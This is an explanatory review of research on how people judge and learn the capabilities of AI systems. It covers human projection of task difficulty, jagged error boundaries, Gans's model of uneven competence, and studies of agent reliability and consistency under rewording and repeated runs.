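The survey shows that people generalise in a regular way, but not what rule they follow. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes a rule, arguing that people judge an AI system much as a teacher judges a pupil from a maths test.

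The teacher assumes that pupils differ in ability, that problems differ in difficulty, and that a more able pupil has a better chance of solving any given problem. Dreyfuss and Raux call this the ability model. Under this model, failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Nearly every able pupil can add 7 and 5, so a pupil who can't is probably weak, but many able pupils fail to solve a difficult equation.

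A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a strong pupil gets 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak pupil gets 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones right. The teacher at first considers a new pupil equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees one answer and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Expected success on a hard problem |
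|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 48% |
| Success on a hard problem | 78% | 59% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 27% | 34% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 25% |

The reasoning is sound for pupils. It goes wrong for a machine if the teacher misjudges which problems the machine finds easy. Human projection, in the sense used here, is the assumption that what makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as

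λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for the AI)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Someone with λ = 1 treats the machine's difficulties as identical to a person's, and someone with λ = 0 sees them as they are.

### Human difficulty and ChatGPT's mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks where human difficulty did not predict the AI's performance. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running on the now very old GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly. It failed on roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

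The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants first tried each problem themselves to get a sense of its difficulty, and they earned money for accurate predictions. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by one percentage point, predicted success fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.67 points for a person.

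On average, people predicted that ChatGPT would answer 80% of these mathematics problems correctly, very close to the true 82%. But they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Asking them only about its overall accuracy would not have revealed these errors.

Participants also saw whether ChatGPT had solved one further problem and could then revise an earlier prediction about a hard problem. As the ability model implies, a success raised their expectations more when the further problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. The effect of difficulty was about twice as large for successes as for failures. Judging by the researchers' estimates, a failure on one of the easiest problems lowered expectations by only about 5 percentage points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

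Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. A typical user doesn't know which tasks resemble a model's training data, but she does know something about how well a person would do them. If she learned about each task separately, she would avoid false generalisations but might need so many examples that she missed out on useful help. How well projection works therefore depends on how closely a model's mistakes match what people find difficult, and with a jagged frontier the match is poor.

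### Expecting one ability for everything

The ability model has a single number for ability in each domain, such as mathematics. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied whether people also expect an AI that is good in one domain to be good in others. They ran the study with 203 American online workers in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

Participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Kelly and colleagues chose older language models that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic. Two thirds of participants saw the true scores after each estimate.

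Participants who never saw the scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and a human partner by only 0.8. Feedback corrected much of this within four to six sets, but after all 16, participants still rated an accurate AI partner about 0.6 questions higher than a human partner who had done equally well.

The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to work out, from right and wrong answers, how able each person is and how hard each question is. Kelly and colleagues applied it to what participants believed about their partners. In the simplest version, a participant's estimate depends on

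*a* − *d*

where *a* is the ability she attributes to her partner and *d* is how difficult she thinks the questions are for that partner. They compared this with a version that has a separate *a* for each topic.

The version with separate abilities predicted participants' later estimates better, so people noticed that a partner was better at some topics than others. But they expected the four abilities to rise and fall together much more for an AI than for a person, even though the real scores of AI and human partners varied across topics in much the same way.

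People who had a weak AI partner at first overestimated it overall but underestimated it on mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. Their estimates for separate topics still didn't match the true scores at the end.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found the same kind of spillover between tasks that have even less in common. In the experiment, 240 Americans used one simulated assistant to find grammar mistakes, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on day trips and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order, and saw the correct answer after every round.

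People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Optimistic people giving high ratings throughout can't fully explain this, because the order of the tasks was random and people also started with higher expectations after a task that the assistant had done well.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, which seems too strict. A user doesn't know how a new assistant's abilities are related, and a good result on one task may be some sign that the whole product is well made. Carrying over about a third of a belief is a mistake only if the abilities are less closely related than this implies.

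This carry-over can be consistent with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that most answers don't change people's beliefs about other questions. Their respondents saw one answer and predicted one specific other answer, while the participants here saw ten answers and predicted how an assistant would do at a whole new task. Many answers can together create a general impression even if each is too weak to change a specific prediction.

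That impression forms slowly. Suppose a user believes that an assistant is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. By Bayes' rule, one more right answer should raise her estimate by (1 − 0.6) / (10 + 1), or 3.6 percentage points. Biswas and colleagues measured how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking them in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their beliefs. The beliefs then moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied, so although participants generalised from one task to the next, they learned too little from each one.

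### All or nothing

Projection can also affect which tasks people give to an AI. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projects fully will never settle on dividing work between people and an AI. If she sees the AI do better than people on hard problems, she concludes that it is more capable overall and so must be better at easy problems too. She concludes that it must be worse at everything if she sees it do worse than people on easy problems.

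They tested this with a game in which the best strategy was to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. People had solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. For each of 60 problems, participants chose a person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who would do ten more problems of each kind.

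Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo, typed out its answers and was described in language one might use for a person. Others saw it presented as a "black box", described without any human features. The problems and success rates were the same in both cases.

Of the 59 participants given Morgan, the AI with a human-like presentation, 34% gave it every problem, compared with 15% of the 58 given the black box. Participants with the black box more often made the best choice, which was to give the AI only the hard problems (73% against 55%). Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a human-like presentation encourages people to expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

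The result is suggestive, but the groups were small and the black box also lowered participants' expectations of the AI from the start. The difference in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard. For the later sample, they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

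Even without projection, some participants would have given the AI everything. Someone who tried the AI and a person 15 times each on the easy problems would see the AI do better than the person about one time in six, by luck alone. Most of the people who worked with Morgan also found the best division of labour, which someone who projects fully would never settle on. Giving the AI everything was also a fairly small mistake in this game. It would produce 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for refusing the AI.

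### Mistakes that no reasonable person would make

People may also judge a mistake by how strange it is. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches a user's question to the closest one in a set of prepared questions and shows that question's answer, which the website's staff have checked. Its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked.

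Suppose a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other.

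They then showed five conversations to each of 905 people who had or were expecting children. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained useless answers, which were reasonable misunderstandings for half the participants and unreasonable ones for the rest. Trust fell in both groups after the useless answers, but the drop was 75% larger in the group that saw unreasonable misunderstandings. At the end, 39% of that group asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to a collection of articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

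Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others. These percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the result on which link people chose is more reliable.

The experiment shows that people draw a stronger conclusion from a strange mistake than from an ordinary one, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so in general. Dewey made both kinds of mistake and was mostly accurate, so its strange mistakes were a poor reason to give up on it. But a parent who didn't know this couldn't rule out that the strange mistakes came from a worse chatbot.

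### An experiment in which easy mistakes hardly mattered

If people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans, they should be less willing to use a tool that fails at easy tasks than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected this but found no significant difference. Their study deserves considerable weight because they announced their hypotheses in advance, recruited 577 Americans with quotas for age, gender and race, and measured what people would pay to use the tool.

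The tool drew diagrams from written descriptions. Participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or another complication. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed, and saw a summary at the end.

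They then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. The price was then set at random, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it and wrote a description for the tool. The best bid under these rules is what the chance is worth to the participant, so someone who expects to succeed half the time and doesn't mind risk should bid 25 cents.

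People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). The gap also did not grow with the number of errors.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that difficulty may have had some effect. People who saw errors on easy diagrams became less positive about how useful AI was to them, compared with people who saw errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams also bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this difference in bids only in an exploratory analysis, so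 it needs a new test.

### Matching expectations and being clear

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions depend on an error boundary's alignment (how well it matches what the user already expected) and its clarity (how certain she is about where it lies). She can quickly learn a tool that matches her expectations, because a few examples are enough to confirm them. But she can learn a surprising boundary if she has enough experience or the pattern is obvious.

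A tool's limits can be both expected and clear even if the tool doesn't resemble a person. A calculator multiplies huge numbers and can't hold a conversation, but nobody finds that confusing. Most people don't expect an assistant to write a good legal summary and then miscount its paragraphs. If it always miscounts, they can learn to count for themselves, but if it miscounts only now and then, the limit is unclear as well as unexpected.

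In the diagram experiment, errors on easy diagrams were unexpected but just as easy to notice as errors on hard ones. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, with all the errors at one end. If people cared mainly about clarity, they would have little reason to prefer one tool to the other.

The pattern was much harder to see in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation game. The AI failed a third of the time on both kinds of problem, and participants could not tell from an individual problem whether it would fail. They had to estimate success rates from a few results, so their assumptions about ability could affect their estimates more.

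The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on a very easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a very hard one. With a prize of 50 cents, that difference is worth about 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, and their margin of error includes both 2.5 cents and no effect. So projection may be real but too small to have shown up in the bids, at least after a mistake.

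Averaging the bids could have hidden a larger effect. Someone who learned that the tool failed at easy diagrams should have bid less for those and more for hard ones, and someone who saw the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. The new diagrams included two easy ones, two hard ones and four in between, so two people with very different mental models might have had the same average bid.

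The parenting experiment instead kept the questions the same and varied how strange the answers were. A person may forgive a wrong drawing of a simple diagram more readily than an answer about baby food when she asked about car seats, because the second mistake suggests that the system didn't register her question at all. None of these experiments varied both the difficulty of the task and the strangeness of the mistake.

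Anthis and colleagues propose to test their explanation by making the pattern harder to notice. They could make errors occur only when a label contains an unusual character, or at random, and could tell some participants the rule. They expect participants who can't see a pattern to bid less, and expect seeing a pattern to matter more than whether the errors fall on easy or hard tasks.

A clear boundary also requires a pattern that people could learn. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such patterns in models' answers to 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill required. They counted a skill as a weak spot if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. With one outlier excluded, GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak spots, which contained 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one,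 which contained 11%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that the boundary can become less clear as models improve, because nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors were on skills where it was usually right.

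## Why are a model's weak spots hard to map?

Language models often fail at tasks that look much like ones they do well, so users can't tell from a task's appearance whether to give it to a model. A mathematical model of the problem suggests that finding the weak spots can take a great many checks, and that cautious users may stop looking too soon. Knowing where the weak spots are matters less as a language model improves, unless users respond by giving it riskier work.

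### Two consulting tasks, one model

An error boundary is a jagged frontier when it doesn't follow how hard tasks are for people, so that tasks which look alike fall on opposite sides. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts.

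About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, ranging from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in some interview notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training materials. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and that consultants tended to adopt its wrong conclusion.

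Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations made with GPT-4 more coherent even when they were wrong, so they couldn't use the quality of the writing to spot errors. The training materials didn't help people spot the problem either. They slightly improved work on the shoe task, but people who had them did worse on the brand task than people with GPT-4 alone. That last difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

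The experiment shows that such traps exist, but not how common they are. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used only one task outside the frontier, which they had designed and pretested so that GPT-4 would fail if someone simply pasted in the instructions. Newer models replaced GPT-4 long ago and might well solve that task, but they are still uneven. In the 2026 test of how well agents judge time, Claude Fable 5.1 was poor at working for a set time, which is easy for a person with a clock.

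### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, sets out a simple mathematical model of this unevenness. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points on the line, scattered at random, the AI has the right answer. Everywhere else it estimates the answer from the nearest known point on each side. The true answer wanders unpredictably between the two, so the estimate is least reliable in the middle of the gap. For a task at distance *a* from one known point and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is

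σ² = *ab* / (*a* + *b*)

In a gap 8 units long, this error is 2 in the middle and about 0.9 one unit from either end. In a gap 2 units long, it never exceeds 0.5.

The user can't see where the known points are. At best she knows the AI's average quality, and this can mislead her even if it is accurate. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span she experiences is therefore

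0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If she considers anything over 6 metres unsafe, the engineer's average would wrongly reassure her. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A person who arrives at a random place is more likely to land in a large gap than a small one, because large gaps take up more room.

Doubling the density of pylons in the same pattern gives spans of 1 and 4 metres. The plain average falls to 2.5 metres and the experienced average to 3.4. But the second is still 1.36 times the first, and the walker still spends 80% of her walk on the longer spans. Gans suggests that this helps explain why models can improve on benchmarks and still surprise people with their failures.

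That explanation is only partly convincing, because the unevenness stays the same only in relative terms. A walker who can tolerate 6 metres can now cross every span safely.

The relative unevenness can also change if builders choose where to put new pylons. If a 10-metre stretch has spans of 2 and 8 metres, a pylon in the middle of the longer span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, with an experienced average of 3.6 metres. A pylon in the middle of the shorter span instead leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, with an experienced average of 6.6 metres. A benchmark that counted every span once would show the same improvement in both cases, so a developer who aimed only to raise that score would have no reason to work on the worst gap.

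### When to use an AI without a map

Let λ be the number of known points per unit of length, so that the average gap is 1/λ. If the points are scattered at random, the average task falls in a gap twice that long, and its expected squared error is 1/(3λ). Let *q* be the error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to check. A user who can't tell good tasks from bad ones has to hand over all of them or none, and according to Gans she should use the AI only if

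*q* ≥ 1/(3λ)

The table applies Gans's formulas to a user with a fixed *q* and AI systems of increasing density. A gain of 1 means a perfect answer to every task. A user with a map knows the expected error for each task and gives the AI only the tasks where it helps.

| Density of known points | Tasks better done without the AI | Average gain without a map | Average gain with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
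| Half the threshold | 65% | 0 (she refuses the AI) | 0.18 |
| At the threshold | 39% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Twice the threshold | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Four times the threshold | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At the threshold, the AI is worth using for 61% of tasks, but a user without a map of where it fails gains nothing from it. Doubling the density cuts the share of tasks for which it isn't worth using from 39% to 12%, and cuts the extra gain from having a map from 0.34 to 0.05. Under these assumptions, a good enough AI is worth using even for someone who doesn't know where it fails.

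This depends on *q* staying the same. If the user responds to a model with twice the density by giving it work where errors do twice as much harm, *q* halves. The two changes cancel out, so the map is worth as much to her as before.

### How fast can a user learn the map?

A user can build a map by checking results. Gans starts with an ideal learner who assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability, and who always tests the task she is least sure about. After enough checks, her uncertainty about that task is at most proportional to

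γ*ₜ* / *t*

where *t* is the number of checks and γ*ₜ* is the most that *t* checks could reveal about the map. If γ*ₜ* stayed constant, twice as many checks would halve this limit. But it grows with *t*, and it grows faster when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks.

The number of checks needed rises steeply with the number of ways in which tasks differ. Under one standard assumption about a rough map, and ignoring smaller terms, halving the limit takes four times as many checks if tasks differ in one respect and about 2,000 times as many if they differ in ten. Someone who uses an assistant only to turn invoices into a spreadsheet might learn its habits in an afternoon, while someone who asks it for anything that comes up may never learn them.

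This result guarantees that the ideal learner will do at least this well. Gans calls it a speed limit on mastery, but it doesn't rule out faster learning, for example by finding a simple rule behind the errors or hearing about errors other people have found.

Learning this way is also too risky for most users, because it means trying the AI where it might fail. Gans therefore considers a cautious user who hands over a task only when she is confident that the error will be below *q*, and who gets feedback only on those tasks. She learns nothing about the tasks she avoids, so she keeps avoiding them. Gans calls this an abstention trap. For example, if an assistant summarizes a lease badly, she may stop asking for legal summaries and so not find out that a later version does them well.

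She can more easily find improvements in tasks similar to those she already gives the assistant. If it starts to summarise business letters better than she expected, she may give it a simple contract next.

The trap is strongest if users learn only from work that matters. They can easily escape it by asking for a summary of a lease they already understand, or by hearing that a colleague got a good summary. Many people may not think to check, since they get no sign that their caution has become unnecessary.

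### Are the gaps random?

Gans assumes that known points are scattered at random and are equally dense everywhere on average, which he describes as a simplification. Real training is uneven. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote a 2025 post in which the AI developer Andrej Karpathy explains that models "spike" in ability near subjects where a computer can verify answers, because developers can use those checks to reward models in training. As a rough rule, users can expect more from models in areas such as mathematics and programming than in areas where answers are harder to check.

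Such a pattern can make the gaps both worse and easier to predict. In Gans's model, the gap that a user experiences on average is the plain average multiplied by

1 + CV²

where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. With evenly spaced points this factor is 1, with random ones it is 2, and with points that cluster together it is higher still. But if the clusters follow subjects that users can recognise, a user needs far fewer checks to learn where the large gaps are.

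Errors can also follow a pattern that users can't see. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studied small neural networks that took lists of weights as input and predicted which category would come next. The right prediction depended partly on whether a certain total was low, medium or high. The networks' average error was tiny, but their probabilities were off by about 0.25 on some specially constructed sequences. When they misclassified a total, it was usually close to a cutoff between two of these levels. The errors might look random to someone who saw only the lists, but anyone who knew the cutoffs would know which predictions to check. These were toy networks, so the result shows only that a system can be very accurate on average and still have errors with a hidden pattern.

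Gans also assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real users mostly choose tasks they expect the model to get right, and common requests probably resemble more of its training text. If someone spent 80% of her walk on the 2-metre spans, her experienced average would be 3.2 metres, better than the plain average of 5, so the benchmark would make the AI look worse than it was for her. Gans offers no data on which tasks people bring, so it is unclear whether typical users meet more or fewer of a model's weak spots than a benchmark suggests.

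### Different results on the same subject

It is natural to map a model's weak spots by subject. A user who sees a model do well on a few medical questions may trust it with others. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for predictions from tables of data. They asked four language models, all now old, to predict a missing table entry from most of its row, without any examples to learn from. The 316 tasks came from 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport.

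The researchers scored each task by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the answer is yes than to one where it is no. Guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o-mini had a median of 0.72 across the datasets' main tasks, but many datasets contained some tasks where it scored below 0.5 and others where it scored above 0.9. The dataset a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores, and 13% for a small Llama model.

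This is partly because some entries are hard for anyone to predict from the rest of the row. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each score by that of a conventional program trained on the right answers. After this adjustment, the dataset explained 53% of the variation in scores for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama. So the models did have stronger and weaker subjects, but this was hard to see in their raw results. Users mostly care about the raw results, since a hard question doesn't make a wrong prediction any more useful to them.

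A model's rating of its own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable guide to its score. The spread of its predictions was more informative, partly because models sometimes fail by giving nearly the same answer for every case. A user with a long list of cases can check for this without knowing the right answers.

The two models also tended to do well on the same tasks. GPT-4o-mini's scores explained about half the variation in Llama's, so some of what a user learns about one model's weak spots may carry over to another's.

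### Simple boundaries and random ones

Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely compared different patterns of AI errors. One exception is the game by Bansal and colleagues, in which workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from the AI adviser and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The researchers varied two properties of the adviser's errors, with 25 workers in each condition.

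Workers earned more when the adviser's errors were simpler to describe, such as when it failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible explanations to rule out.

The other was how reliably the description separated errors from successes. In some conditions, the adviser was always right about objects that didn't fit the description and wrong about 70%, 85% or 100% of those that did. Workers in these conditions improved with practice, and eventually nearly all made the best choice. In another condition, the adviser was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of those that didn't. Workers in that condition hardly improved, and only about half made the best choice even near the end.

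The payoffs may have contributed to this last result. Accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earns an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with nothing for ignoring it. Workers therefore had little to gain from learning to trust the adviser on those objects, and one loss cancelled the gains from four successes. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

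Errors can seem random just because the user can't see what separates them from successes. Bansal and colleagues point out that a machine may distinguish between two cases that look the same to a person. This apparent randomness is separate from the randomness of sampling.

Some systems have no simple boundary between what they do well and what they do badly. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI agent that learned to play the arcade game Amidar well enough to finish most or all of the first level. Its score plummeted when the researchers removed the enemies, which would make the game easier for a person. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for new ones, so there was no sensible explanation of its choices to give a user.

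### Would a simpler assistant be better?

Druce and colleagues worked in an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In their main study, people defended a base in the video game StarCraft II and could hand some of their soldiers to an AI. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the rounds, according to hidden rules. Under one rule, it failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

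This rule is short and involves no randomness, but no player would guess it. Many instead explained the AI's behaviour in human terms, such as saying it was scared of big enemies. The researchers found no evidence that people got better at using the AI until they saw explanations of its actions. After that, players made better choices about when to use it, and some lured enemies out of the bottom left to keep it working. The same people played before and after the explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain.

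Druce and colleagues suggest that people may work better with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable one that is hard to understand. Their study didn't compare the two, and the suggestion is theirs rather than a conclusion of the whole programme. Bansal and colleagues go less far, recommending that developers consider giving up a little accuracy to make errors easier to predict.

The payoffs in their game show how large the difference in ability can be before this argument fails. Suppose a simple assistant gets six tasks out of ten right, and the user knows exactly which six. She earns 24 cents by accepting only those. A more capable assistant gets nine out of ten right, but she can't predict which one it will get wrong. If she accepts everything, she earns 36 cents but loses 16, leaving her with 20, so the simple assistant is better for her. If the capable one were right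 95% of the time, she would average 30 cents and should prefer it. At 92%, she would average the same amount with either assistant.

The capable assistant is the better choice at a lower accuracy if mistakes cost little or are easy to catch. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, the assistant would need to be right just over 80% of the time. If the user could catch every error with a 1-cent check, it would need to be right just over 85% of the time.

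There is a good case for a simpler assistant when it is only modestly less capable and mistakes would be serious, but not when the difference in ability is large. For language models the difference is usually large, because a program with easily predicted limits can't attempt most of what people ask of them. A user who needs to avoid serious mistakes can still get some of the benefit of simplicity by giving a capable model only a few kinds of task and checking its work until she knows how it tends to perform on them. However, she won't discover what else it could do for her.

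## Does a model behave the same way when a task is repeated?

The AI agents tested by mid-2026 mostly succeeded or failed on the same tasks each time, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. An assistant's character can also shift within a conversation, and the conversation's subject seems to affect this more than its length does.

### Why two runs can differ

Sampling is the best-known cause of differences between repeated runs. Developers can often switch it off by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, but the results can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how the hardware divides up the work and how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens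 are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the software picks, and therefore the rest of the reply.

The agent's surroundings change too. A web page it read yesterday may be offline today. If an assistant remembers earlier chats or is partway through a conversation, its input differs even when the user types the same words.

### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times and recording *p*, the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all *T* tasks of

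(2*p* − 1)²

A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Suppose two agents each succeed half the time on a set of ten tasks. One always completes the same five and fails the other five, so its outcome consistency is 1 and a user can learn which tasks it fails. The other has a 50% chance of success on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0 and it has no particular weak spots to learn.

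The score is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's accuracy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, although its failures are random. An agent that almost never succeeds scores close to 1. Using few runs also inflates the score. With five runs per task, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

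### Fifteen agents, two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the model changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

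The researchers calculated twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether results, steps and costs stay the same. Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when the wording, tools or data formats change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Safety is reported separately so that averaging doesn't hide a rare disaster.

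Accuracy rose far more than reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two tests, the least accurate agent got 17% of tasks right and had a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate got 80% right and had a reliability of 0.85. Nearly four fifths of the gain in reliability came from the stronger agent's stated confidence matching its results more closely. Overall consistency was 0.72 for the weaker agent and 0.77 for the stronger one. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced, and newer models have since replaced both.

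The two scales aren't directly comparable, so a smaller rise in reliability doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that agents would become perfectly reliable in about three years if reliability kept rising at a constant rate. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

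The table gives averages over both tests for five of the agents. The last two columns show accuracy after a change as a share of the original accuracy. The Gemini figures are averages of those on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | After rewording | After format changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
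| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues stress that agents which can solve a task often fail to do so every time, but their figures also show that failures were far from random. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed at random, it would succeed on its next attempt at a task 80% of the time, whatever had happened on the last one. Its consistency score implies that it would succeed on the same task again about 93% of the time after a success, but only about a quarter of the time after a failure. For GPT-5.5, the figures are about 86% and a third. A user with a recurring task can therefore learn a good deal from a single attempt, and should usually change something after a failure instead of just trying again.

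An earlier version of the study reported lower scores because its formula gave a zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. The researchers have since corrected the formula.

Consistency also depends on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall consistency of 0.84 on one test and 0.61 on the other. Agents generally scored lower on GAIA, where the open web allows more ways to do a task. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, and their costs varied. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Variety is sometimes useful, such as when someone wants different party ideas each time they ask.

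### Saying it differently

Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4o write five versions of each request that were supposed to mean the same thing. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from about 47% to 32% with the reworded requests, so it kept 69% of its original accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%, falling from about 79% to 70%.

Changes to the environment disrupted the agents much less than unfamiliar wording did. The researchers renamed and reordered data fields and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most agents coped with both the data changes and the tool failures.

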